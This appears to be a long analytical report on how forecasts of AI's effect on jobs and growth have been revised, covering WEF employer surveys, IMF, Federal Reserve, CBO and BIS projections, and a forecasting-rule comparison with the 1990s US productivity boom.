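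Respondents sorted job roles into four groups: large roles they expected to grow, large roles that would shrink, large roles that would stay the same, and small but strategically important roles that would grow. They then estimated the size of the changes. Two of the groups are for growing roles and only one is for shrinking roles, which may bias the totals towards growth.

The Forum averages the answers for each role and multiplies the average by the ILO's estimate of how many employees have that role worldwide. Suppose 100 companies name cashiers. If 20 expect 10% more of them, 50 expect 30% fewer and 30 expect no change, the average is (20 × 10 − 50 × 30)/100 = −13%. With 50 million cashiers in the world, the estimate would be 6.5 million jobs lost. The Forum's calculation also allows for the share of each company's workforce in the role.

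To estimate global totals, the World Economic Forum assumes that the plans of large companies apply to everyone in the same role, including the staff of small shops. The International Labour Organization has no occupational data for China, so the Forum also assumes that China has the same mix of jobs as the rest of the world, which adds 580 million employees. It leaves out roles that too few respondents mention. The 2025 totals therefore cover 1.18 billion of the world's 2.76 billion employees, and each worker at a surveyed company represents about 84 employees.

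Respondents also name the trends behind the changes they expect. In 2025 the categories were technology, the green transition, demographics, economic uncertainty and geopolitical conflict. The 2018 and 2020 totals were narrower, because the Forum attributed them to machines taking over work from people.

### Why the total swings

Each edition covers a different set of jobs. The Forum stated how many jobs the set included in 2025, and the numbers for the other years can be calculated from its other figures.

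| Edition | Target year | Created (m) | Displaced (m) | Net (m) | Jobs covered | Net share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2022 | 133 | 75 | +58 | about 1.15bn | +5% |
| 2020 | 2025 | 97 | 85 | +12 | 1.3bn to 1.7bn | about +1% |
| 2023 | 2027 | 69 | 83 | −14 | about 660m | −2% |
| 2025 | 2030 | 170 | 92 | +78 | 1.18bn | +7% |
| 2027 | 2032 | 217 | 128 | +89 | about 1.5bn | +6% |

The 2018 figure comes from the World Economic Forum's *Machines Will Do More Tasks Than Humans by 2025* (2018). Companies with about 15 million employees expected to add 1.74 million jobs and cut 984,000, and the Forum multiplied both numbers by about 76. Applying the same factor to the 15 million employees gives a base of roughly 1.15 billion. That looks too high for a total meant to cover only large non-farm employers in 20 economies, so the true base may be smaller and the net share larger. For 2023,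 the 152 million jobs expected to be created or displaced were 23% of the jobs covered, the share in the headline of Catacora (2024), *WEF Expects 23% of Jobs Will Change by 2027 Because of AI*.

The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2020* (2020) forecast a net gain in jobs, but the answers of the companies it surveyed implied a net loss. They expected roles that were becoming redundant to shrink from 15.4% of their workforce to 9%, a loss of 6.4%, and emerging roles to grow from 7.8% to 13.5%, a gain of 5.7%. The Forum's totals were 85 million jobs displaced and 97 million created. If these totals match the survey percentages, the first implies that the forecast covered 1.33 billion jobs and the second implies 1.70 billion. The Forum may have weighted industries or countries in a way that explains the difference. If 1.33 billion is right for both, the gain is only 76 million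 and the net figure is −9 million, so the fall to −14 million in 2023 would have been small.

The largest swing, of 92 million jobs, came between 2023 and 2025. Farmworkers account for 35 million of it, assuming that the 2023 edition had no similar boom in farming. They were the fastest-growing role in absolute terms in 2025, and the World Economic Forum put this down mainly to the green transition. Without them, the 2025 forecast is a gain of 43 million on about 980 million jobs, or 4.4%. Applied to the 660 million jobs of 2023, 4.4% would be a gain of 29 million. The swing then divides into

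92 = 35 (farmworkers) + 14 (more jobs covered) + 43 (different answers)

Applying the larger base first gives −7 million for the base and 64 million for the answers. Changes in base and scope therefore explain between 30% and 53% of the swing. The rest comes from the answers, but different companies responded and the Forum had partly rewritten the questions.

The forecast net gain in jobs rose by 11 million between the 2025 and 2027 editions, but fell from 6.6% to about 6% as a share of the jobs covered. According to Gibson (2026), in *One in seven will be left behind despite 89m net new jobs*, the forecast for farmworkers also dropped, from 35 million extra jobs to 12 million. That drop of 23 million is many times larger than the whole net effect forecast for AI in either edition.

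### AI's part in the totals

In 2025, employers expected AI and information processing to create 11 million jobs and displace 9 million by 2030. The survey's 2027 edition has AI creating about 19 million and displacing about 18 million by 2032, with a net gain of 0.4 million. AI accounts for about 9% of the 217 million jobs created and 14% of the 128 million displaced, but the headline of The Avenue Mail's newspaper report, *AI to create 217 million jobs, displace 128 million workers by 2032* (2026), attributes all of them to AI. *Tech Innovations Tend to be Net Job Creators* (2025), a chart from the bank MUFG, makes a similar mistake. It uses the totals of 170 million jobs created and 92 million displaced, although the text beneath the title lists demographics and the green transition among the causes.

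A fairer comparison with 2018 and 2020 would include only technology. For 2025, *WEF Future of Jobs Report 2025 Highlights*, an unofficial summary, gives net effects of +9.9 million jobs for wider digital access, +1.8 million for AI and −4.8 million for robots. Energy technology adds another million, for a total of about 8 million. For 2027, 中财网's *WEF报告：AI虽剧烈颠覆就业 2032年仍将净增8900万岗位* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives an equivalent figure of 23 million. The technology-only series therefore runs from +58 million to +12, +8 and +23 million, with no figure for 2023. After 2018, it varies much less than the headline series, and it is never negative in the editions with a figure.

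The number of jobs that employers expect AI to displace is the best evidence in the series that they revised their expectations. The jobs covered grew by about a quarter between 2025 and 2027, so growth at the same rate would have raised expected displacement from 9 million to about 11 million. The new figure is 18 million, 60% more than that. The real increase may be larger, because the 2025 category also included information processing. But 18 million is only about 1.2% of the jobs covered, spread over five years.

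The net gain of 0.4 million is unreliable because it is the small difference between two large estimates. An error of 5% in either would be enough to make it negative.

### Machines' share of the work

The Forum also asks employers what share of work machines do now and what share they expect machines to do in future. The expected share is the Forum's only forecast that readers can check against later editions.

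| Edition | Machines' share at the time | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 29% | 42% by 2022, more than half by 2025 |
| 2020 | about a third | 47% by 2025 |
| 2023 | about a third | 42% by 2027 |
| 2025 | 22%, plus 30% shared with people | 34%, plus 33% shared, by 2030 |

Employers expected machines' share of work to rise by 13 percentage points in the four years to 2022, but by the 2023 edition it had risen by only 4 or 5. Irving Wladawsky-Berger, who summarised that edition on a blog, reports that companies had automated more slowly than they had anticipated. In 2020 the Forum wrote that its finding of parity by 2025 "continues to hold", although employers had already lowered their forecast for that year from more than half to 47%. By 2023 they had lowered it again, since a straight line from a third in 2023 to their forecast of 42% in 2027 gives about 38% in 2025, nine points below the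 2020 forecast.

The outcome for 2025 depends on how shared work is counted, because that year the Forum added a third category for tasks done by people and machines together. Employers surveyed in mid-2024 said machines alone did 22% of tasks. Counting half of the shared work as done by machines gives 37%, close to the interpolated forecast from 2023. Counting all of it gives 52%, which would make the 2018 forecast correct. But the 2018 survey asked employers to divide all working hours between people and machines, so they would have had to credit machines with nearly all shared work to reach that figure. The 2018 forecast was probably about 15 points too high.

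Both revisions were downward and brought the forecast nearer to the likely outcome. Anchoring produces this pattern, but two revisions are too few to establish it.

The 2023 cut was a sensible response to experience, since machines' share of the work had not moved in three years, despite what employers had planned. It came just after ChatGPT had shown what language models could do, and the Forum itself noted estimates that such models could already automate 15% of tasks, and perhaps 50% with added software to correct their errors. But the survey mostly measures how fast companies adopt AI, so the forecast could fall while AI's abilities grew.

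In 2025 employers again expected a large increase, with the share of tasks that technology does mostly alone rising 12 points in five years, to 34% in 2030. If only a third of that increase happens, as with the 2018 forecast for 2022, the share will be 26%. That fraction comes from a period before language models, so it may now be too low.

### Skills and occupations

Employers also estimate what share of workers' core skills will change within about five years. The estimate was 42% in 2018, 57% in 2020, 44% in 2023, 39% in 2025 and 40% in the 2027 edition. It peaked in the first year of the pandemic, then fell while AI improved quickly. Each estimate covers a different period, so the changes between editions aren't revisions. Nobody can check the estimates' accuracy, because the Forum doesn't ask later how many skills changed.

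The fall may be because employers have already absorbed part of the change. AI literacy now ranks first among the skills they consider core, so a worker who needs it today no longer counts as facing a future change. It is also possible that managers find the question hard and settle on something like two-fifths. On other questions, employers did become more worried. They expect 64 in every 100 workers to need training by 2032, up from 59 in the previous edition, and 14 to go without it, up from 11.

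The lists of occupations show more about AI than any of the totals. In 2023 employers expected moderate growth in jobs for graphic designers. In 2025 graphic designers were just outside the ten fastest-declining roles, and the World Economic Forum suggested that generative AI might be the reason. Software and applications developers were still among the fastest-growing roles in 2025. By 2027 employers expected 22% fewer web developers and 16% fewer software testers, and 24% of employers expected to need programming skills less. They still expected rapid growth in related roles such as full-stack engineers, who build both the parts of a website that users see and the parts they don't. Employers seem to have changed their minds about particular kinds of work that AI became good at.

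### The limits of asking employers

Personnel directors know which posts their companies plan to cut next year but have no special insight into 2032. Their long-range answers seem to reflect conditions at the time of the survey. The net forecast was high in 2018, fell during the pandemic, turned negative in 2023 after the highest inflation in almost 40 years, and recovered in 2025. The 2027 edition fits this pattern less well. Its total is the highest so far, even though more than three-quarters of the employers who foresee trade restrictions, geopolitical tensions, high interest rates or weak growth expect them to hurt their business.

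The companies that answer also change between editions. The 2018 edition surveyed just over 300 companies, which employed more than 15 million people, or about 50,000 each. The 2023 edition surveyed more than 800, with about 14,000 employees each, and the 2027 edition more than 1,500, with about 16,000 each. Some answers have changed too quickly for shifts in opinion alone to explain. The World Economic Forum reported that the share of employers who thought hiring from more diverse groups would help them find staff rose from just over 10% in 2023 to 47% in 2025. The share planning to speed up automation fell from 80% to 73% over the same period, even though AI was improving quickly. Changes in which companies responded or how the questions were worded could account for either shift.

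The Forum could reduce this problem by publishing results for the companies that answer two editions in a row. Those companies could also report how many people they employ in each role, so that the Forum could compare their earlier forecasts with their actual hiring and job cuts. At present, nobody asks companies to explain wrong forecasts, such as expecting to cut a tenth of their clerks and then hiring more, and respondents lose nothing by guessing.

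The Forum might object that it isn't trying to predict. It has held since the first edition that the decisions leaders make today will determine the outcome, and a warning that prompts companies to retrain their staff is useful even if the forecast turns out wrong. In January 2026 it published four scenarios for AI and jobs in 2030 because businesses were "still divided" about AI's direction, according to the World Economic Forum's *Jobs and the Future of Work* (2026). The averages in the main reports hide that division. If half of companies expect AI to shrink a role by 20% and half expect the role to grow by 20%, the Forum's method gives a change of zero, the same as if every company expected no change.

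## Official forecasts of the IMF, central banks and budget offices

Official forecasters revise their figures more often than the World Economic Forum does, and they have to commit to a number for next year. The IMF has published five forecasts of world growth in 2026 since October 2025, and Federal Reserve officials submit new projections every quarter. These forecasts cover the whole economy, so readers have to work out AI's part from the explanations. Most of the AI-related revisions so far reflect company spending on building AI, and very few reflect gains from using it.

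### Investment now, productivity later

AI can raise growth through two channels. Spending on data centres, chips and power supplies adds to demand as soon as companies place the orders. Later, people who use AI may produce more per hour, which would add to supply. In *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*, IMF head Georgieva (2026) calls the current boom a demand shock and expects the supply shock to follow. The BIS bulletin *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes the effects on demand as already large and the effects on supply as uncertain in size and timing.

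Investment and productivity gains affect growth differently over time. Suppose American companies spend $100 billion on new data centres in one year, of which $60 billion pays for imported servers and chips. GDP counts what a country produces, so US output rises by $40 billion and output in the exporting countries by $60 billion. If the companies spend another $100 billion the next year, they add nothing to growth, because growth measures the change in output. If they spend $80 billion, they reduce growth. A productivity gain lasts, because workers who have become faster stay faster without new spending.

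An upgrade to next year's growth forecast because of data centres is therefore little evidence about whether AI will make an economy more productive. The upgrade would be correct whether AI went on to transform office work or lost its investors their money.

Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that spending on data centres and their equipment has reached 0.8% of GDP in the United States and over 1% in Australia. Global AI investment is about $500 billion a year, or roughly 0.4% of world output. People in the industry, many of whom would profit from it, expect $3 trillion to $4 trillion a year by 2030. If spending rose to that level in equal steps, each year's increase would equal 0.5% to 0.7% of today's world output, a large part of the world economy's normal growth of about 3%. The effect on growth would be smaller than this, because some of the money would pay for higher prices or replace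 other investment. Even so, a forecaster's assumption about how fast this spending grows affects a growth forecast for 2027 more than any estimate of time saved per task.

Rising share prices also add to demand, because households that own shares spend more when they feel richer. AI firms' share of the US stock market rose from 24% to 40% between 2022 and 2025, according to Aldasoro and colleagues. A fall in share prices could reverse the effect. The IMF's *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom* (2026) puts the value of the US stock market at 226% of annual output, compared with 132% in 2001. A 10% fall would therefore now destroy wealth worth 23% of a year's output, compared with 13% in 2001.

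### Five forecasts for one year

The table shows how the IMF's forecasts changed. The war in the Middle East began between the January and April editions.

| Edition | World, 2026 | World, 2027 | US, 2026 | Oil price assumed for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 3.1% | 3.2% | 2.1% | before the war |
| January 2026 | 3.3% | 3.2% | 2.4% | before the war |
| April 2026 | 3.1% | 3.2% | about 2.3% | $82 |
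| July 2026 | 3.0% | 3.4% | 2.3% | $89 |
| October 2026 | 3.1% | 3.4% | 2.3% | $96 |

In October 2025 the IMF named AI investment and lower US tariffs as the main reasons that growth had been slightly better than expected (Axios, *The global economy is still on a path to slower growth*, 2025). In January 2026 it raised its growth forecast for the year by 0.2 percentage points, citing the surge in AI investment, easier trade tensions, government spending and cheap finance. It did not say how much of the increase came from each.

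Even if AI investment explained the entire US upgrade of 0.3 points, it would directly account for less than a quarter of the world upgrade. The IMF weights countries by purchasing power, which gives the United States about 15% of the world total, so the US upgrade added about 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045 points to world growth. Orders for Asian chips would raise AI's share somewhat. The new forecast was close to the IMF's forecast from a year earlier, before the tariffs, which suggests that AI spending mostly made up for lost trade.

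The net changes in the IMF's world growth forecasts between April and July had little to do with AI. The IMF cut its 2026 growth forecast for the Middle East and Central Asia by 1.2 percentage points and raised its 2027 forecast by 1.9 points, because it now expected the Strait of Hormuz, a route for about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil, to reopen later. The region produces roughly 7.5% of world output, so these revisions alone lowered the world forecast by 0.09 points for 2026 and raised it by 0.14 points for 2027. That accounts for nearly all of the world revision for 2026 and most of the one for 2027. Upgrades for countries that make AI equipment and downgrades for other countries roughly cancelled out.

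The IMF's October forecast is the clearest case of an upgrade because of AI. The IMF again delayed its assumed date for the reopening of the strait, this time to March 2027, and cut Saudi Arabia's 2026 growth forecast by 5 points, yet it raised the world forecast by 0.1 points. *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (Lawder, 2026) attributes the improvement largely to spending on AI infrastructure. The US forecast for 2026 stayed at 2.3%, while the forecast for advanced economies as a group rose from 1.7% in July to 2.1% (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*), so the group's upgrade must have come from other rich countries.

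Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) helps separate the effect of AI from that of the war. The IMF estimates that closing the strait would have cut world growth in 2026 by 0.9 points, but that other oil supplies and lower stocks reduced the loss to about 0.3. Subtracting 0.3 from January's forecast of 3.3% gives 3.0%. October's forecast was 3.1%, so everything else since January, including the AI boom, added about 0.1 points on balance. Rounding makes this uncertain, but the boom has changed the world total much less than headlines about AI holding up the global economy imply.

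It has changed the distribution of growth much more. Xinhua reports that 32 economies now account for 95% of world growth, down from 54 in April, and that the IMF lowered its growth forecasts for nearly half of all economies.

### The countries that make the hardware

In the first quarter of 2026, the four largest net exporters of AI hardware (Taiwan, South Korea, Thailand and Malaysia) grew on average 4.4 percentage points faster, at an annual rate, than the IMF had forecast in April. Other countries grew on average 0.3 points slower than forecast, according to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update* (July 2026). These must be simple averages across countries, because world growth beat its forecast, at 3.0% against 2.7%. The four exporters produce only about 4% of world output, too little to offset a 0.3-point shortfall in the weighted average for the rest of the world. China, which has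 a much larger weight, also exceeded expectations.

The United States, where most of the spending takes place, grew by 2.1% against a forecast of 2.5%. Business investment was strong, but so were imports, as in the data centre example, so US GDP alone is a poor guide to the size of the boom.

One such surprise came in Korea, whose economy grew at an annual rate of 7.5% in that quarter, when the IMF had expected 1.8%. Because these are annual rates, the gap over one quarter left output about 1.4% higher than expected. If the IMF had left its growth forecasts for the remaining quarters alone, its forecast for Korea's 2026 growth would have risen by about 1.4 points. It raised the forecast by only 0.7 points, to 2.6% (*Press Briefing Transcript*, 2026). The IMF must have expected Korea to lose about half of the gain later in the year, because of either slower AI spending or expensive energy.

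In October the IMF again raised its forecast for Korea, along with those for Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand. It assumed, as it had in July, that the AI boom would moderate. If a forecaster keeps expecting a slowdown that doesn't arrive, it will keep revising its forecasts up, which is the pattern anchoring produces.

Investment can't grow by half every year for long, so the IMF can reasonably expect a slowdown, and raising its forecasts when the slowdown fails to arrive can be rational. But this justifies upgrades only for risks already included in the baseline. The IMF treats a collapse in AI share prices as a separate risk, beyond the moderation that its baseline assumes, and in July it described overall risks as tilted to the downside. The absence of a collapse was therefore no reason to raise the baseline. The second upgrade for the exporters looks like mild anchoring to growth measured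 before the boom, though two upgrades in a row are weak evidence.

GDP forecasts also understate the gains of AI-exporting countries. Much of the increase in the value of AI exports came from higher prices, which real GDP leaves out, and Aldasoro and colleagues note that national incomes in Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore rose substantially more than output. These gains were concentrated in a few companies. Five firms earned 43% of Korea's export revenue in the first quarter of 2026, up from 27% two years before.

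### A forecast without AI productivity

In July the IMF stated that its projections include "no exogenous boost to productivity growth" from AI, meaning that its economists did not raise their productivity forecasts in anticipation of gains from AI. Gains already in the data could still affect the forecast, and the IMF lists strong productivity among the supports for US growth. In April its then chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, told reporters that the macroeconomic data did not yet reflect AI adoption, according to IANS's *AI boom yet to lift global productivity* (2026).

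The IMF publishes estimates of what the second channel could add, but as scenarios. In January it calculated that AI could raise world output by 0.3% in 2026 if the productivity gains began that year. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IMF Sees AI Lifting Growth but Warns of Correction Risk* puts the medium-term gain at 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points a year. In October, Georgieva wrote that the boost could be around half a point a year over the next decade, near the middle of that range. So the IMF's productivity estimate hardly changed during 2026, although AI models improved a great deal.

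Leaving an expected gain of half a point out of a forecast that ends in 2027 makes little difference. If the gain builds up steadily and averages 0.5 points over ten years, it is only 0.09 points in the first year, since the yearly gains would be 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 times that amount. A gain that small would barely show after rounding.

Over five years the gain would add up to about 1.4% of GDP, which makes an assumption of zero harder to defend. Every figure in the IMF's January range is positive, and zero would be the right average only if AI were about as likely to lower productivity as to raise it. However, Celasun and colleagues found that the IMF's forecasts for two to five years ahead have tended to be too high, so leaving out a likely gain may offset some of that optimism. Offsetting errors are still a bad basis for a budget, because a reader can't tell when one of them will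 stop.

The IMF's estimates of the downside are about as large as its estimates of the gain. In October 2025 it calculated that a moderate fall in AI share prices, together with tighter financial conditions, would reduce world growth by 0.4 percentage points. The IMF's October 2026 edition contains a scenario for commodity and bond markets, which is relevant to AI because AI companies increasingly borrow to pay for data centres. According to Georgieva, the largest cloud companies issued less than 1% of new investment-grade bonds two years ago and now issue 10%. If borrowing became much more expensive, the first channel could shrink before the second started.

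### The Federal Reserve's longer-run growth rate

Federal Reserve officials publish forecasts of economic growth for the next few years and for the "longer run", after temporary shocks have passed. The median longer-run forecast rose from 1.8% in December 2025 to 2.0% in March 2026. Investment booms should not affect this rate, so it is the closest thing in their projections to a forecast of the second channel.

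Longer-run growth is roughly growth in hours worked plus growth in output per hour. CBO expects lower immigration and an ageing population to slow labour force growth. If Federal Reserve officials agree, they must have raised their estimate of productivity growth by more than 0.2 points to arrive at 2.0% for longer-run growth. That increase would be more than twice what CBO attributes to AI.

But a median can exaggerate a change of opinion. When all 19 officials submit forecasts, the median is the tenth highest. If ten officials chose 1.8% and nine chose 2.0%, the median would be 1.8%, and it would jump to 2.0% if one official switched. The officials also don't say how much of their figure depends on AI. Some may have been responding to several years of good productivity data that began before companies widely used generative AI. The March revision is consistent with officials changing their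 views about AI, but it doesn't show that they did.

The staff's September description of the economy covers only the first channel. In the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026), the committee that sets interest rates, staff credit the AI buildout with strong business investment and strong imports of high-tech equipment. They also attribute inflation, estimated at 3.8% in August, partly to the buildout, which had raised the prices of consumer technology goods. In their review of the economic situation, staff do not mention AI making workers more productive. They note that spending by US households and companies was growing faster than GDP, as one would expect when much of the equipment is imported.

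These findings complicate the Trump administration's argument that AI justifies lower interest rates. That argument depends on the second channel, but the first raises demand before supply, which pushes up prices and interest rates. By September, investors thought the Federal Reserve would probably raise rates. Yields on US government bonds had risen about 0.35 percentage points since its previous meeting, and some market commentators attributed part of the rise to AI companies competing with the government for savings.

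Officials find this hard to interpret because, as Aldasoro and colleagues explain, rapid growth may mean that the economy's capacity has increased or that people are temporarily spending more, and AI can cause both at once. A central bank that mistakes an investment boom for higher productivity will keep interest rates too low. An official who raised their estimate of the longer-run rate in March because investment was strong would have made this mistake, and the published median does not show how many did.

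### CBO's tenth of a point

Of these institutions, only CBO states a figure for AI's effect on productivity in its central forecast. In December 2024 it described the effects only as uncertain, but its February 2026 budget projections added 0.1 percentage points a year to growth from 2026 to 2036. *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares this with total growth of 1.8% a year, which means AI accounts for about a twentieth of the growth CBO expects.

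An analyst comparing CBO's growth forecasts before 2026 could hardly have predicted this change, and even afterwards it is not visible in the totals. The forecast for the years after 2026 stayed much the same because, according to CBO (2026), some factors raised it while others, including slower labour force growth, lowered it. Without the AI gain, the forecast would have fallen slightly.

CBO expects productivity to grow faster as more firms use generative AI, but its caution about adoption, like Acemoglu's, keeps its figure close to the lower end of the published estimates. Aldasoro and colleagues put the median estimate at about 0.5 percentage points of total factor productivity growth a year, five times CBO's figure. CBO aims for the middle of the likely outcomes, so it must think that most economists who have published an estimate are too optimistic, or that many of the estimates describe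 a period after its own ends. Both views are defensible, and the first may be right because people who expect large effects may be more likely to write papers about them.

If AI added 0.5 percentage points to growth instead of the 0.1 that CBO estimates, its forecast of average growth would rise from 1.8% to 2.2%. That would close only a third of the gap with the 3.0% the administration expects.

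CBO's figure also reflects economic developments only up to 3 December 2025, so it takes no account of 2026 data on AI investment or use. Since then, models have improved greatly, and the Federal Reserve has had to worry about rising prices, whereas CBO expected a quarter-point cut in interest rates, as the journalists Lawder and Cowan reported. The next baseline will show whether CBO treats its first estimate as an anchor. If it publishes 0.1 again, readers will need an explanation of which new evidence it considered to tell whether the evidence balanced out or nobody recalculated the number.

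### Who moved first

Institutions revised their forecasts in a different order for AI investment than for productivity. The IMF was already crediting AI investment in October 2025, and it raised its forecasts for that reason in January and October 2026. On productivity, CBO moved first, with a forecast it had settled in December. The Federal Reserve's median rose in March, the same month the ECB presented staff scenarios of 0.2 to 0.4 points a year. Four months later, the IMF's forecast did not include productivity gains.

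| Institution | AI productivity in its central forecast | Other figures it has published |
|---|---|---|
| CBO, February 2026 | 0.1 pp a year | – |
| Federal Reserve, March 2026 | not separated from longer-run growth of 2.0% | – |
| ECB staff, March 2026 | – | scenarios of 0.2 to 0.4 pp a year |
| IMF, July 2026 | none added | 0.1 to 0.8 pp a year in January, about 0.5 pp in October |
| BIS, July 2026 | makes no forecast of its own here | median of published estimates, about 0.5 pp a year |

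This does not fit herding well. An institution that wanted to stay close to the others would have moved towards the median of 0.5 points, and neither CBO nor the ECB did. The IMF had a figure near that median and still left it out of its forecast.

The BIS has become more cautious. Its 2024 model used a gain of 1.5 points a year, taken from estimates of labour productivity. The median estimate in its 2026 bulletin is 0.5 points of total factor productivity, which converts to about 0.75 points of labour productivity, half the earlier figure. The bulletin summarises other people's estimates and makes no forecast, so this isn't strictly a revision. The figure probably fell because Acemoglu's formula and the estimates based on it appeared in the meantime.

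Forecasts of the first channel moved together. Aldasoro and colleagues compare private forecasters' October 2025 and June 2026 predictions of 2026 growth for twelve economies, using FocusEconomics surveys. Investment was an important reason for the upgrades in several countries. The IMF revised its own forecasts over the same period and gave a similar explanation, but this could have happened without copying, since everyone can read the same national accounts and export figures. The IMF raised its forecast for Korea in July, after the strong first quarter, so the data are enough to explain the timing.

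The comparison of private forecasts has its own weakness, because it covers all investment, including roads built by governments and lorries replaced by companies. To connect investment with AI, the BIS economists group fourteen rich countries by their scores on an index of AI preparedness. They find that business investment has grown faster since late 2023 in the countries with high scores. But the index measures conditions in 2023, such as how well a country could adopt digital technology, so these countries might have invested more even without ChatGPT.

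That index comes from the IMF, and Georgieva's article also uses it. The BIS bulletin takes its projections of business investment from the OECD and one of its estimates of AI's effect on inflation from Goldman Sachs. A finance ministry that finds similar views on AI investment in IMF, BIS and OECD reports is therefore getting fewer independent opinions than it may think. This matters little for investment figures, since companies report what they spend and customs figures confirm it, but more for productivity estimates. The median of 0.5 points summarises many of the same papers, based on the same few trials, that the ECB and others used for their own estimates.

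## How official forecasters revised in earlier technology booms

AI still lacks the long record of forecasts and outcomes that exists for computers and solar power. US productivity growth rose in the 1990s as firms bought computers, then fell back about a decade later. Solar panels spread much faster than the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, had projected. In both cases, official forecasters published new figures every year, so we can see how quickly they revised their expectations.

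### Five years late in the 1990s

US labour productivity grew by 2.8% a year in the 25 years before 1974, and by only about 1.5% a year after that. In a review of its own forecasting record, CBO (2023) dates the recovery to 1997, when growth rose to an average of more than 3% a year for nearly a decade. Other economists date it to around 1995.

*Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004; published in the *Journal of Monetary Economics* in 2007) collects the long-run forecasts that economists made at the time. The forecasts come from CBO, the president's Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) and the Philadelphia Fed's *Survey of Professional Forecasters* (SPF), which asks private economists once a year to forecast average growth over ten years. All figures in the table are percentages.

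| Start of | CBO | CEA | SPF average | Previous year's growth, as reported then | Same year's growth, as reported in 2004 | Simple learning rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 1996 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 1997 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 1998 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 1999 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
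| 2000 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 2001 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 2002 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 2003 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| 2004 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 2.6 |

The levels are not directly comparable, because CBO's forecasts cover 11 years and the CEA's only six to nine. The timing is much the same in all three. Forecasts dipped or stayed flat until 1997, and the CEA still forecast 1.3% in early 1999. The largest revisions came in 2000, about five years after growth picked up. Individual economists revised no faster. Alan Blinder put trend growth at 1.1% in 1997, and Robert Gordon raised his estimate from 1.85% in 1999 to 2.25% in 2000 and 2.5% in 2003.

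According to Kishor's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?*, the typical forecast of productivity growth in the Survey of Professional Forecasters was about 1.5% a year from 1992 to 1998, far below the 2.1% to 2.7% a year that followed over the next decades. But the official data gave forecasters little reason to go higher. In early 1997, the government estimated that productivity had grown just 0.7% a year over the previous ten years, so 1.5% was generous. The official estimate of growth in 1996 was also 0.7% in January 1997, but had been revised to 2.5% by January 1999.

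### A rule that imitates the forecasters

Edge and colleagues asked whether a simple rule, using only the productivity data available at the time, would have given similar forecasts. Each year the rule moves its estimate of long-run growth part of the way towards the latest figure:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest year's growth − old estimate)

In January 2000 the rule's estimate was 1.9%. A year later the data showed growth of 4.4% in 2000, so the estimate became 1.9 + 0.115 × (4.4 − 1.9) = 2.2%.

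The weight of 0.115 depends on how often the trend really changes. Each year's growth is the trend plus noise, such as the effects of a recession, and the trend itself drifts. If φ is the variance of the yearly changes in trend divided by the variance of the noise, the best weight is

λ = (φ/2) × (−1 + √(1 + 4/φ))

A weight of 0.115 corresponds to a φ of about 0.015, which means that the noise in a typical year is about eight times as large as the change in trend. Edge and colleagues took the weight from an earlier study of GDP growth with data up to 1995, rather than choosing it to match the forecasters. That study found a weight of 0.03 a quarter, or 1 − 0.97⁴ = 0.115 a year.

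Measured as changes since 1995, the rule's estimates nevertheless follow the SPF average closely, including the dips in 1997 and 2002. A weight of about 0.10 fits the SPF best, while a weight of 0.22 makes the estimates jump around too much. The rule also roughly reproduces the CEA's forecasts in the 1970s, which fell in steps from 2.8% in 1970 to 1.5% in 1979 after productivity slowed.

A forecaster who follows this rule closes 11.5% of the remaining gap each year, so it takes almost six years to close half of it. If growth jumped permanently from 1.5% to 3%, the forecast would be 2.2% after five years. It would still be below 2.6% after ten, so the period covered by a ten-year forecast made at the start of the boom would end before the forecaster had fully recognised the change.

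Revised data for earlier years contributed more to the jump in 2000 than the new data for 1999 did. Applied to the 2.8% growth reported for 1999, the rule would have raised the estimate from 1.4% to about 1.6%. The estimate rose to 1.9% because the government had also revised its figures for earlier years. Some of these revisions came from a change in definition, since statisticians had begun to count software as investment. The new methods added about 0.4 percentage points a year to measured GDP growth in 1987–94, before the boom, and only 0.2 points in 1995–98. Part of the decade's largest upward revision therefore did not reflect any effect of computers on the economy.

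Edge and colleagues also put the rule into a model economy. If everyone in the model recognises a lasting rise in productivity growth at once, they expect to be richer, so they spend more and work less. Interest rates rise, and investment falls sharply. If people learn gradually, hours, investment and output all boom while long-term interest rates rise slowly, which is much closer to what happened in the late 1990s. This supports the idea that slow learning was common among households and firms as well as forecasters.

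### Whether slow was rational

CBO and the SPF panel each raised their forecasts four years in a row from 1998 to 2001. Anchoring produces runs like this, but so does the learning rule, which is the best possible response to data this noisy. Forecasters using the rule raise their forecasts gradually because they can't yet tell a lasting change from a few good years.

Caution had obvious advantages, since the 4.4% growth reported for 2000 was revised to 2.8% within three years, and anyone who had reacted strongly to the first figure would have had to reverse. Estimates of the best weight to give new data are very uncertain, and one study's 90% range included zero, which would mean never changing the forecast. *The Slowdown in US Productivity Growth* (2016), from the Reserve Bank of Australia, notes that economists found very different views of long-run growth plausible within a short time,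 which suggests that the trend changes often, is hard to identify, or both.

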